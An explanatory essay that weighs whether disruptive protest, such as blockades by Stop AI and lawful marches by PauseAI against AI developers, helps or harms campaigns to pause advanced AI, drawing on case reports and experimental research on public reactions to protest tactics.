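# Does disruptive protest help campaigns against dangerous technology? The evidence and how to weigh it

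## What disruptive protest is, and what would count as success

Disruptive protest is nonviolent action that deliberately obstructs other people or causes them trouble or expense, for example by blocking a road or occupying a building. Civil rights campaigners used it, as climate campaigners do now. Since 2024, a small number of people who fear advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have used it against AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Others with the same fear march, petition and lobby lawfully. The two groups disagree about which approach reduces the danger more, and about whether disruption might make things worse.

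On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they were on private property and could carry on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused. On 21 November 2026 hundreds of people marched from the BBC's offices in central London to the Prime Minister's office in Downing Street (Anews, *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns*, 2026). The British branch of PauseAI, a group that requires its protesters to obey the law, organised the march.

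Both groups wanted the companies to stop building more capable AI. The marchers asked for a pause, a temporary or conditional halt, and the people at the door wanted a permanent ban. Would the people at the door have done more for their cause, or less, if they had moved those few steps to the sidewalk?

### From petition to blockade

The mildest tactics are petitions, lobbying and open letters. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Marches and pickets are the next mildest. Picketers stand outside a building with signs and try to persuade the people going in. Shu (2025), in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*, describes a typical protest in London in June 2025, where about 60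 people joined PauseAI because, the group said, Google DeepMind had released a model without keeping its promises on risk assessment. These tactics are conventionally called peaceful campaigning, meaning lawful pressure that obstructs nobody, although people who block doorways by sitting in them are usually peaceful too.

A protest is disruptive when it obstructs people deliberately, as when a picket stops letting them through. A march down a main street isn't disruptive in this sense, because it holds up traffic only as a side effect. One event can include both kinds of protest. On the day in November 2026 when the AI developer Anthropic first sold shares to the public, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its headquarters, and police arrested at least four for blocking the front doors (Pho 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). Most of the others were only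 picketing.

In an occupation, people enter a place and stay. Students occupied the lobby of OpenAI's Washington office in August 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Stop Stealing Our Future'* (2026) reported 13 arrests. The students were protesting about jobs, drinking water and the company's lobbying, so a count of disruptive protests against AI developers will include some that did not call for a pause.

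Whether a protest is disruptive is separate from whether it is legal. Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political purpose, usually by people who accept arrest. The climate group Extinction Rebellion's *The Rebel Agreement* (2019) asks members to carry no weapons, use no violence and not hide from the legal consequences. Most blockades are civil disobedience, but a lawful strike can also be disruptive and very costly to an employer. A person can also break the law without obstructing anyone. Police jailed the Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter in December 2025 for allegedly going to OpenAI's premises after a judge had barred him from them, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

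Violence means attacks on people, or on property in ways that endanger people. It includes arson, but not the chalk that two Extinction Rebellion activists sprayed on the windows of Meta's New York office in 2025 (Morgan 2026, *Inside the AI resistance*). Studies and commentators often put violence and disruption in one "radical" category, which makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion about either.

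Hunger strikes are hard to classify. In September 2025 Reichstadter set up a folding chair and a chalkboard near an entrance to Anthropic's headquarters and, by Morgan's account, took only vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. He blocked nobody, and the physical strain fell on him. But a hunger strike works through the prospect that someone will come to serious harm unless the other side gives way. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher who fasted outside Google DeepMind's London office that same month, explained in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* that you apply pressure by coming every day and "by actually being annoying". A hunger strike is therefore peaceful if the test is obstruction, but arguably disruptive if the test is whether it imposes a burden on its target. We can learn little about hunger strikes from evidence about roadblocks, so they need separate treatment.

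### PauseAI and Stop AI

PauseAI wants a halt to the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and can keep them under democratic control. PauseAI (2024) proposes that individual countries act at once and that a treaty make the halt global. Shu notes that the group also includes people who would settle for tighter regulation and people who want development to end. PauseAI's code of conduct for protesters rules out physical and verbal aggression and requires them to comply with all applicable laws.

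Stop AI wants governments to ban smarter-than-human AI permanently and to destroy existing general-purpose models that match or exceed GPT-4. In its proposal, Stop AI commits to civil disobedience, including barricading company entrances, and promises never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. Morgan reports that Stop AI's founders met through PauseAI and left because PauseAI does not allow direct action.

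So the two groups differ in their demands as well as their tactics. If a poll found that the public liked PauseAI better, the reason might be the other group's chains or its demand to destroy every existing large model. We therefore can't determine the effect of the tactics by comparing the groups' popularity.

### Company or government

A company can change only its own conduct. If it delays a model or cancels a training run, its rivals may carry on and gain ground. PauseAI acknowledges this in its proposal, saying it does not expect companies or countries to give up their competitive advantage for long unless others do the same.

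One campaign's demand takes this difficulty into account. Stop the AI Race, which Trazzi leads, drew about 400 people to a protest in San Francisco in July 2026. It asks the chief executive of each major laboratory to promise a pause if every other major laboratory credibly does the same, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). The campaign's website cites an interview in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked about a collective pause and answered "I think so". That answer falls short of a public commitment. Even a company that made the conditional commitment would not have to pause until the others signed, and would give up almost nothing before then.

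A government can bind every company in its territory. The 2023 open letter called on laboratories to pause voluntarily, and on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not. Some of the blockaders now also think government must act. Wynd Kaufmyn, whom a jury convicted over the chained door, told Gazetteer SF in *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* that her group was turning from company executives to the legislators in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". A city's powers end at the city limits, though, so even after a complete victory there, campaigners would still need to win over a government with wider authority.

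The place where people protest does not always show whom they want to influence. In October 2026, about two dozen people rallied outside an OpenAI office to demand regulation from Congress, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). This distinction matters more for a blockade than for a rally. A blockade meant to make the company itself change course works by disrupting its business. If the aim is a law, that disruption achieves nothing directly, and success depends on how voters and politicians react to the blockade.

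### What a protest can change

People who say that a protest "worked" may mean any of several things, some of them much easier to achieve than others.

| Outcome | What it means | How one might observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | How much attention the public, press and politicians give the issue, whatever side they take | News articles, web searches, mentions in a legislature |
| Opinion on the issue | How many people favour the policy | Polls about a pause |
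| Opinion of the protesters | How many people approve of the group or its methods | Polls about the group |
| Recruitment and money | Members, volunteers and donations | The group's own records |
| Company conduct | What AI developers do | Delayed releases, cancelled training runs |
| Law | Rules that bind the companies | Statutes, treaties, enforcement |
| Reduction in risk | A lower chance of the harm that people fear | No direct measure exists |

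Campaigners tend to treat these outcomes as one. PauseAI tells supporters in its guide to organising protests that protests often improve public opinion, voting, corporate behaviour and policy, and that there is no evidence of a "backfire" effect unless a protest is violent. A protest backfires when it leaves its cause with less support or worse policy than if it had not happened. But support and policy are separate rows of the table, and a protest can do badly on one and well on the other.

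Insulate Britain, for example, blocked major roads to demand that the British government insulate homes. Transformer reports that the roadblocks were unpopular, but that Social Change Lab, an organisation that studies protest, credits them with greatly raising the profile of home insulation. The group declared that it had failed to meet its goals. More moderate organisations working on the same subject then gained ground, and policy changed. Attention to the issue rose and the protesters' own standing fell, but it is harder to judge whether they deserve credit for the later policy change.

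Obstructing a company and gaining publicity are also separate outcomes. *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), by an organiser of an earlier blockade, gives two purposes for such actions: to be a thorn in the company's side and to raise public attention. Protesters chained a door at OpenAI on a Saturday in February 2025, when, as KQED noted, the offices were closed, so the action can hardly have slowed any work. It may have done quite well as publicity, though. It produced photographs, a prosecution and a trial, and Reichstadter claimed that the blockades had drawn attention "around the world".

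Success in one row also doesn't reliably lead to success in the next. Attention reaches a cause's opponents as well as its supporters, and public sympathy may never lead to a law. Even a law can do harm, since PauseAI itself warns that a pause can backfire if governments implement it badly.

### What would have happened anyway

The effect of a protest is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Researchers call what would have happened the counterfactual. Suppose (the figures are invented) that support for a pause in AI development rises from 40% before a blockade to 43% a month later in the city where it took place, and from 40% to 45% over the same month in similar cities with no blockade. The best estimate is that the blockade reduced support by two percentage points. Support still rose in the city with the blockade because news about AI was changing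 opinion everywhere.

A policy change that follows a protest is correlated with it, but the protest may not have caused it. Stop AI overlooks this when it concludes that the tactic "does work" because Just Stop Oil, a British climate group that blocked roads, demanded an end to new oil and gas licences and Britain then moved to stop issuing them. The tactic may work, but a change of government, or years of lobbying by larger and quieter organisations, could also explain the decision.

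It is also hard to tell how much lawful campaigns contribute to a result. In mid-2025, volunteers for PauseAI and other groups made phone calls opposing a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Shu, who documented the campaign, thought the pressure for that vote had come mostly from higher-level policy work.

Whether a protest counts as a success also depends on what it is compared with. A blockade may help a campaign more than no protest would, but less than a lawful march by the same people on the same day. Someone choosing between a blockade and a march needs to know which helps more, but much of the evidence only compares disruptive protest with no protest.

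A protest may also affect other groups. The radical flank effect is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme part has on its moderate part. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that radicals can draw attention to a subject, which benefits everyone working on it, and that politicians may find the moderates more reasonable by contrast. She said radicals can also make the whole movement look bad, a risk she linked particularly to violence. The writer Anton Leicht fears this second outcome for AI, where he expects a popular movement to give serious safety organisations the reputation of "perceived crackpot protesters".

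Whether a group counts as radical depends on which groups it is compared with. PauseAI is moderate next to Stop AI, but it may be the radical flank next to a think tank that meets officials in private. A group's popularity is therefore a poor measure of its worth to the cause, since it can help other groups while being unpopular or hurt them despite having devoted followers.

### Protest about a harm that has not happened

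Campaigns against dangerous technology differ from most famous protest movements, first because the worst harm they want to prevent lies in the future. Some complaints about AI concern present harms, such as lost jobs and the water that data centres use, but the catastrophe that PauseAI and Stop AI mainly want to prevent has no victims yet whom campaigners could show on camera. Success would be just as hard to see, because a world in which a pause had prevented a disaster would look much like one in which no disaster had been coming. This is why the last row of the table has no measure, and why evidence on protest can cover only changes in opinion, conduct or law. Whether those changes prevented a disaster has to be argued.

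Experts also disagree about the danger. Morgan notes that they differ over what form a catastrophe would take and how likely it is, although in 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Kaufmyn believes there is a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years. Someone who shares that belief will think a padlock on a door is a very mild response, but a passer-by who has heard confident experts on both sides may see only a stranger acting on an odd idea. These campaigns can therefore lose credibility. PauseAI warns protesters in its guide that "some people already think we're crazy" and tells them to be extra careful not to confirm the stereotype.

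Finally, few companies are developing advanced AI. PauseAI wrote in 2024 that virtually all the leading AI companies were in the United States, and the San Francisco marchers of July 2026 could visit the offices of three developers in one afternoon. Unlike climate campaigners, who face millions of drivers and boiler owners, campaigners against advanced AI could conceivably succeed by putting pressure on a handful of company boards, without changing the habits of the whole public. But these companies are racing one another, so a blockade that slowed one of them might mainly help its competitors.

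## The arguments for and against disrupting AI developers

Stop AI made its fullest written case for disruption in an October 2024 press release announcing a sit-in at the gate of OpenAI's San Francisco office. It claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as capable as people at most intellectual work, by repeatedly barricading company offices and data centres. Members would block the gate, accept arrest and come back each time the police released them, until a court kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that someone broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. If a jury agreed, they hoped to keep blocking entrances legally.

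One of the organisers made a more modest claim, that a sit-in creates nuisance and publicity, but stopping AI would take many communities acting together to restrict the data, labour and hardware that the companies need. The organiser saw the arrests partly as a signal to those communities. Stop AI cited a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligent AI. The organiser suspected that most of them didn't feel strongly about it, and wanted to show the worried ones that they could act.

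Nobody has shown that a few people at a gate can halt AI development. A San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn over the chained door, so protesters have not won the legal freedom they hoped for. The organiser's case for disruption is more plausible, but it relies on several separate arguments.

### Why disruption might help

The oldest argument for disruption is that it forces people to pay attention. In his 1963 *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, Martin Luther King wrote that direct action seeks to "foster such a tension" that a community which has refused to negotiate must confront the issue. In 2023, activists who proposed direct action against AI companies borrowed the passage. They expected a blockade to attract reporters, and the coverage to make people think about a danger they had ignored. Politicians would then take seriously a policy they had considered extreme, and a government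 would impose a moratorium.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on how to talk to the public about AI risk, supports the middle of this chain. It credits campaigns that drew public attention to civil rights, climate and gun rights with putting those issues on the political agenda. But gun owners' organisations did much of this through lawful lobbying, so the examples are better evidence for the value of attention in general than for blockades. The next step, what people conclude once they are paying attention, is doubtful. Stop AI's organisers cite the 1963 Children's March in Birmingham, where police turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers. Television viewers could see that injustice for themselves, whereas a photograph of a chained door at OpenAI doesn't show the danger that the protesters fear.

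Defenders of disruption often add that protesters don't have to be liked. Gathercole Lam, in *So what if Extinction Rebellion isn’t popular?*, argues from inside that group that civil disobedience works, citing the suffragettes and the Chartists, who campaigned for the vote in nineteenth-century Britain. The Chartists are a weak example, since their movement had faded decades before Parliament granted most of their demands. On this view, a driver stuck behind a roadblock is angry with the protesters but still learns what they want, and remembers the issue after the anger has passed. One supporter of PauseAI described reacting to Extinction Rebellion this way, disliking the methods but liking the aims. However, that person already sympathised with the aims. Someone who hears for the first time that AI might kill everyone has no such sympathy, and may reject the idea along with the protesters.

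Roger Hallam, who co-founded Extinction Rebellion and helped start Just Stop Oil, defends disruption on different grounds. In *The British Establishment is A Cult*, a 2023 BBC interview, he said he wants to have lived a good life at a time of catastrophe, and he said repeatedly that what works is not his main motive. He thinks that anyone sufficiently horrified will disrupt. No study of protest could refute a duty of that kind, but studies could test his claim that Extinction Rebellion succeeded because its founders cared about telling the truth and not about success.

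Accepting arrest is one way to demonstrate such sincerity. Bystanders see that the protesters will risk jail, infer that they mean what they say, and take the danger more seriously. This could matter for AI because some people suspect that talk of extinction is a marketing trick. PauseAI's *FAQ* includes the question of whether AI companies promote such talk to manipulate the public. Someone who goes to jail for obstructing those companies is hard to suspect of helping them with their marketing. But people also go to jail for mistaken beliefs, so an arrest is evidence that the protester is sincere, not that the danger is real. Hallam's strategy has since changed. In *Who Will Lead the Future?*, recorded after he left prison, his interviewer describes him as moving from civil disobedience towards building a mass movement.

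Disruption could also put pressure on a company directly, by causing delays and expense or making engineers reluctant to work there. If it were severe enough, executives might slow development. An office blockade seems unlikely to be that disruptive, because companies train their models in data centres elsewhere and many engineers can work from home for a day. Employees have more power. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab essay published by Waging Nonviolence, credits staff walkouts with Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI in drone warfare. Google needed its employees' labour, which outside protesters cannot withhold. Protesters would have to persuade employees to act, and if they mainly led safety researchers to resign, the remaining staff would be those least worried about the technology.

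Finally, activists argue that the ordinary channels have failed. The Bristol Cable (2021) gives the example of the British marches against the Iraq War, which were huge and well organised but did not prevent it. It also cites David Bailey of the University of Birmingham, who with colleagues compared protests in various countries and found that strikes, occupations and civil disobedience were much more likely to achieve something. This is some evidence for militant tactics, but groups may choose them when they are already strong, as a union does when it has the members for a strike, and that strength would then explain some of the success.

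Lawful campaigners against AI are outspent. Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of political fundraising committees, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. The campaigners may also be short of time. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade, but that campaign took twenty years to win its first major law, which will discourage anyone who expects AGI within a few years. However, the weakness of lawful campaigning is not evidence that blockades work faster.

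### Objections and replies

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht opposes any deliberate attempt to build a popular movement around AI safety, even one that marches but never blockades anything. He argues that most people outside a small circle of experts don't know the field, so a protest may be the first they hear of it. Opponents can then hold the protesters' worst moments against researchers and lobbyists who had nothing to do with them. He points to the damage the field suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur whose exchange collapsed, even though the press made less of that connection than it makes of visible protests.

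After the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) presented both groups as facing questions, although both reject violence. Similar names make it harder for groups to keep separate reputations. A reader commenting on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026) thought that PauseAI and PauseAI US would share a reputation whatever disclaimers they issued.

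Supporters of disruption reply that radicals can help moderates. Commons Library's *Disruptive protest tactics* reports that blockades of the M25, London's orbital motorway, increased public support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Leicht accepts that vocal activists can have this effect, but only when the public can clearly tell them apart from the moderates. Friends of the Earth had been well known for decades, whereas most passers-by probably couldn't name a moderate AI safety organisation. Officials who deal with those organisations can more easily tell them apart from the radicals, so a blockade might make moderates look reasonable to ministers while voters blame them for the disruption.

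Critics of the 2023 proposals also feared that blockades would turn AI engineers against safety work. Richard Ngo, who disclosed that he worked at OpenAI at the time, described a more gradual version of this problem in a debate that year about pausing AI. He imagined two futures for people concerned with AI safety. In one, they know more than anyone about the newest systems, attract the brightest young researchers, and can staff competent regulators once the public demands rules. In the other, they come to resemble the environmental movement. They reach more people but alienate the experts, become pessimistic, and oppose useful safety research because it might also help the companies. He mentioned a friend in machine learning who had been called "worse than Hitler".

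Ngo admitted that he had exaggerated both pictures. He thought public advocacy for strong rules could be valuable, and he asked people campaigning for a pause to protect their culture, not to give up. One reader replied that the pictures could easily be reversed. The friendly researchers might make progress too slowly, or speed up the race by drawing talent into it, while the mass movement might win laws and international cooperation. Another thought that people had turned to advocacy because they expected dangerous AI sooner, which left less time for research and made a pause more useful. These arguments don't show whether protests outside an office change how engineers inside treat safety work. Finding out would require evidence from the engineers, and a friend's story is very weak evidence.

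People working inside companies and governments have the most to lose from such hostility. Their approach has had real successes. Transformer credits it with a transparency regime in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, Britain's AI Security Institute, which evaluates new models, and testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. In *No more neutral experts*, Leicht attributes the British institute and an international summit to repeated meetings between safety advocates and Rishi Sunak, then prime minister.

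Campaigners reply that these gains have proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law. In early 2025, even Leicht wrote of the end of the "2023 Playbook". Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says in *Facing a changing industry, AI activists rethink their strategy* that government policy will not deliver change "unless power is built from below".

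Writing for Social Change Lab, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) make a similar case in *AI in on the march*. In passages that Transformer quotes, they describe most AI advocacy as slow, led by experts and cut off from the public, and suggest that social movements may be particularly well suited to a technology that changes fast and unpredictably. Social Change Lab has some stake in this conclusion because it sought $52,750, in *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, to test messages on the subject.

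Gains made through inside influence are fragile, which is a good reason to want public support behind them. But a movement can build that support entirely through marches, unions and local meetings. The Waging Nonviolence essay names five things that movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a story to tell, resources, and political openings. Blockades are not among them, although the essay credits Extinction Rebellion's disruption of London in 2019 with forcing the climate into the headlines. Much of the case for "protest" therefore doesn't settle whether anyone should block an entrance, and much of Leicht's case against it applies equally to a lawful march.

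Another objection is that protest could turn AI into a party issue. A pause has supporters in both parties, but it may lose conservatives if they come to see it as a demand of left-wing activists. Some protesters already use language that could have this effect. Morgan reports that the Extinction Rebellion activists at Meta's New York office chalked "Zuck Loves Trump" on the windows, and that Kaufmyn describes her own campaign as "anti-fascist". Leicht points out that the opposition that defeated the federal ban on state AI laws came through figures on the right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. He believes it worked because senators thought it was genuine. If an organised campaign had stirred it up, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf (fake grassroots support).

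Supporters of a movement reply that a vote counts no matter who prompted it. Leicht answers that politicians care about a few thousand protesters mainly as a sign of what millions think, and discount that sign if they believe someone manufactured it. This seems fair for small protests, but it applies less as a movement grows large enough to affect elections.

Protest also tends to simplify the danger. Stop AI has carried a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All", and its 2024 press release treated extinction as nearly certain. A sympathetic reader warned that this would make the group look like cranks, and the organiser broadly accepted the criticism. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, Elmore and Miles discuss the joke about a placard covered in tiny, precise text. One defence of simplifying in their dialogue is that advocacy is closer to everyday speech than to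 science, and nobody qualifies every sentence in conversation. A short slogan also need not be false, as with a sign they discuss that said only "Careful Now".

Stop AI has moved away from the starkest message. Its leader Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, said that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down", and the group now talks about jobs and surveillance too. But Leicht warns that if the message broadens in this way, people who join over other grievances may take over the movement. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) counts more than 800 American community groups with such grievances, organising against data centres that they fear will drain water and raise electricity bills. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) argues that the field may still need a broader base to get what it wants.

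Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that a movement might win the wrong policies. Leicht argues that the right safety rules keep changing with the technology, while popular movements need simple demands and tend to treat a change of demand as betrayal. His example is a pause at the level of GPT-4, which he considered basically unworkable by 2025. PauseAI asks for something very close to this. Movements also need visible victories, and some apparent victories may be harmful. If a company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally, campaigners might celebrate while the danger grew. Companies under public pressure might also put their effort into looking safe.

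Leicht draws a comparison with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives around one demand but could not easily transfer them to another cause. A critic replied that much of the same coalition had reassembled within a decade, behind the same leader and with new demands. If the critic is right, movements are more flexible than Leicht allows, although the critic agreed that demands which keep expanding seldom make good policy. Leicht's objection also applies more to vague demands than to disruptive tactics, since people could blockade an office in support of a carefully drafted bill.

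### Why PauseAI protests but obeys the law

PauseAI shares several of these worries but still protests. Felix de Simone, an organising director at its American branch, told Transformer that a pause is already broadly popular and that the group's job is to turn that popularity into action. On this view, persuading people matters less than making them feel free to speak up, which a visible, orderly crowd can do. Supporters of the group say its protests aim to make AI danger acceptable to talk about.

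Legal protest is meant to avoid the drawbacks of disruption. De Simone says campaigners must avoid the party divisions that grew up around climate change "at all costs", and PauseAI worries in its protest guide about seeming crazy. Both concerns favour protesters who look like ordinary citizens. But people may not notice such protests. Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike partly because a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him. Holly Elmore, who directs PauseAI US, has said its protests are often very small because people who understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". If a lawful protest of 60 people gets almost no coverage and a blockade by six gets a great deal, PauseAI loses publicity by being cautious.

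### How far the climate comparison holds

Both sides constantly compare AI with climate change, where disruptive protest has been common. The comparison may mislead in three respects.

Scientists broadly agree that adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere is harmful, so a climate protester can refer a doubtful passer-by to them. AI protesters can't do the same for extinction, because AI experts don't broadly agree about that risk. Defenders of direct action reply that a moratorium makes sense even if AI threatens only lesser catastrophes. They add that Extinction Rebellion grew large while making claims that went beyond the science, which suggests that the public rarely checks such claims. But a group that recruits well with exaggerated claims can still fail to persuade officials, whose scientific advisers can check the claims.

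Climate change was also a familiar subject long before activists glued themselves to roads, so one more roadblock changes few people's idea of environmentalists. But an early AI blockade could fix the public's first impression of everyone who worries about the technology. Early protests can therefore help or harm a campaign more than later ones, which is a reason to take care but not necessarily a reason to avoid protesting. The computer scientist Erik Hoel, quoted in Transformer, thinks activism was the right response to climate change in 1970, before anyone had a complete plan, and that AI campaigners should do the same.

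The third difference is what happens when a movement wins a badly designed law. A wasteful climate policy usually still cuts some emissions, but a badly designed pause might restrain only the most careful companies, or move the work to countries with weaker rules. Campaigners reply that this is a reason to demand good policy, which is true but assumes that they will control the details. The climate record is also less reassuring than the comparison implies, because, as Ngo noted, environmentalists have often blocked nuclear power, which could have reduced emissions.

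### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about values, as with Hallam's view of a good life, but most of it is about facts, where evidence could in principle change people's minds.

| Question | Supporters of disruption expect | Critics expect |
|---|---|---|
| What do people remember after a blockade? | The issue, even if they disliked the protesters | The protesters, and a poor opinion of their cause |
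| How does a radical group affect moderates? | Moderates look reasonable beside it | The public can't tell them apart, and moderates share the blame |
| Does accepting arrest persuade anyone? | Yes, because it proves sincerity | It looks fanatical when the danger is unfamiliar |
| Can outsiders impose a cost that changes a company's plans? | Yes, through lost time, reputation or staff | Work continues, and engineers grow hostile to safety |
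| Does disruption divide opinion by party? | Concern about AI is broad enough to survive it | One party comes to reject the cause |
| Would lawful campaigning achieve as much in the time available? | No, since it is slow, outspent and easy to ignore | Yes, or at least it does less damage |
| What laws does public pressure produce? | Restrictions that inside influence could not win or keep | Crude or outdated rules that may increase the danger |

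## Experiments on how people react to disruptive tactics

Experiments can test parts of this disagreement, particularly what people think after hearing about a blockade and how a radical group affects a moderate one. Participants usually read a short, invented news report, called a vignette. Researchers randomly assign each person one version of the report. The protesters might march in one version and block a road in another. Everyone then answers the same questions about the protesters and their cause, and sometimes about whether they would sign a petition or attend an event themselves.

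Researchers randomly assign what each person reads, so the groups should hold similar opinions on average beforehand. If the people who read about the blockade end up less sympathetic, the blockade is probably the reason. This provides the counterfactual that real protests lack, but only for the effect of reading about a protest.

### The activist's dilemma

*The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports the best-known results. It describes six experiments, with 3,399 participants in total according to Psyciencia, a psychology website. The experiments covered movements including animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Some participants read about moderate protests and others read about extreme ones. The researchers define extreme protests as actions that people perceive as harmful to others, highly disruptive, or both, and their examples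 include blocking highways and vandalising property.

*Extreme action costs popular support for protest movements, new study finds* (2020) summarises six experiments. In all six, people supported a movement less when it used extreme tactics, and in five they also became less favourable to its central cause. Their ideology and earlier views on the issue made little difference, and even natural sympathisers tended to withdraw support. These results count against the argument that people can dislike a blockade and still come to support its aims.

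The researchers also examined why support fell. In the last three experiments, participants who read about extreme protests judged them more immoral and felt less emotional connection to the movement. They then identified with the movement less, and so supported it less. The order of these steps is less certain than the overall loss of support, because someone might call a protest immoral because they already dislike the protesters. If the order is right, a blockade should reduce support less when onlookers think it is justified. Kovacheff suggested in Stanford Social Innovation Review that activists try to appear more moral and build closer emotional ties with the public. That would be harder for people who block AI companies, because many onlookers doubt that AI is dangerous.

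Activists may not expect extreme tactics to lose them support. *Extreme protest tactics reduce popular support for social movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that self-identified political activists were willing to use extreme tactics because they thought the tactics would win public support.

The "dilemma" is that the same tactics also attract attention. The evidence for this comes from earlier research, because the six experiments had every participant read about a protest and so could not test it. James Özden, who founded Social Change Lab and worked extensively with Extinction Rebellion, makes this objection in a critique of *Feinberg et al., 2020*. He argues that outside the laboratory a radical protest generally gets far more coverage, so it may win more support in total even if it impresses each reader less.

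The extra publicity helps only if the average reader ends up more favourable than someone who heard nothing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that 10,000 people read about a march and 5% of them become supporters, a gain of 500. If 200,000 people read about a blockade and 1% become supporters, the gain is 2,000 and Özden is right. But if 1% of those readers stop supporting the cause instead, it loses 2,000 supporters, and the extra publicity has made things worse.

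### Compared with hearing about no protest

Dylan Bugden's 2020 experiment on American climate activism is useful because it had a control group. According to *Worth the Risk?* (Joly, Wagner and Carstens, 2025), both peaceful protest and civil disobedience increased support for the movement relative to that group, but only among Democrats and Independents who accepted that humans cause climate change. This suggests that civil disobedience can strengthen support among people who already believe in the problem but is unlikely to persuade others.

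Animal rights protests have done worse. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Better for Animals* describes an experiment in Britain and Australia in which people read about either a vegan protest or a control protest. Those who read about the vegan protest thought worse of vegans and defended eating meat more strongly, whether or not the protest was disruptive. In a British experiment, participants read about disruptions of horse races, activists openly taking sheep from farms, or blockades of KFC drive-throughs, each with one of three kinds of message. Most combinations of tactic and message worsened attitudes to animals and reduced support for policies to protect them. The KFC blockades did the most harm and the horse-race disruptions the least.

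A protest can have a positive or negative effect on people who read about it, depending on the cause. Extra attention to an AI blockade might not help, even though attention seems to have helped the climate movement among people who already accepted the science. A lawful march could also lose support if the public found the cause itself irritating.

### Isolating the roadblock

The word "extreme" can describe many different tactics. In a meta-analysis of experiments on nonviolent and violent tactics, Orazani and colleagues (2021) found that reading about nonviolent protest makes people more likely to support the protesters' cause. That is a good reason to avoid violence, but it doesn't help a campaign choose between a march and a sit-in, since both are nonviolent.

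Comparing a march with a sit-in can mislead if the two also differ in size, location or the people they inconvenience, so Joly and colleagues kept nearly everything the same across the protests they compared. In June 2023 they gave about 1,700 people in Germany a realistic report of a climate protest beside the transport ministry in Berlin. In one version the protesters demonstrated in a park next to the building, in another they blocked the adjacent street, and in a third they blocked the street and bystanders used force against them.

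On a scale from 1 to 11, average support for the protesters' actions was 8.0 when they protested in the park and 5.9 when they blocked the street. When bystanders intervened in the blockade, it was 5.6, not significantly different from the blockade alone. This is some evidence against the idea that harsh treatment wins protesters sympathy, although for ethical reasons the researchers did not describe severe violence. Support for the protesters' demands was about the same in all three groups. The blockade also did not noticeably change feelings towards other climate activists or how likely people were to vote for the main parties.

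The sample was not representative. The researchers recruited people through social media and their own mailing list, and 67% were men. Respondents also leaned further left than the German public, but the pattern was much the same among right-leaning voters and regular drivers. The bigger problem is that Germans had been reading about road blockades for months. Among respondents who read that the protesters stayed in the park, 23% still thought they had blocked the street. Joly and colleagues accept that one report may have been too weak to change the impression people already had.

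Earlier experiments on nonviolent disruption conflict, as Joly and colleagues explain. Gonzatti, Hunger and Hutter (2023) found that street blockades and damage to artworks by the German group Last Generation won less support than peaceful demonstrations did. Huff and Kruszewska (2016) asked people whether a government should negotiate with a movement, and found no significant difference between movements that occupied places and movements that demonstrated. Arves, Cunningham and McCulloch (2019) found that news of hunger strikes or demonstrations improved people's opinion of rebel groups, while news of blockades or sit-ins had no significant effect. This is one of the few experimental results on hunger strikes, and it is mildly encouraging for people who fast outside AI companies. But it may not apply to them, because two or three people fasting outside a company are very different from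 a rebel group fighting a government.

Vote Earth Now's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* describes research by Nylund and colleagues, who found that extreme climate protests reduced support for the movement but increased people's concern about the climate and their intentions to act. Together with the German result, this supports the claim that protesters can be unpopular without hurting their cause. Feinberg and colleagues' results are evidence against that claim. The results may differ because Feinberg and colleagues chose different causes or tested more harmful tactics, or because people with settled views on climate change are hard to persuade either way. Fewer people have settled views about AI, so a blockade could change more minds, in either direction.

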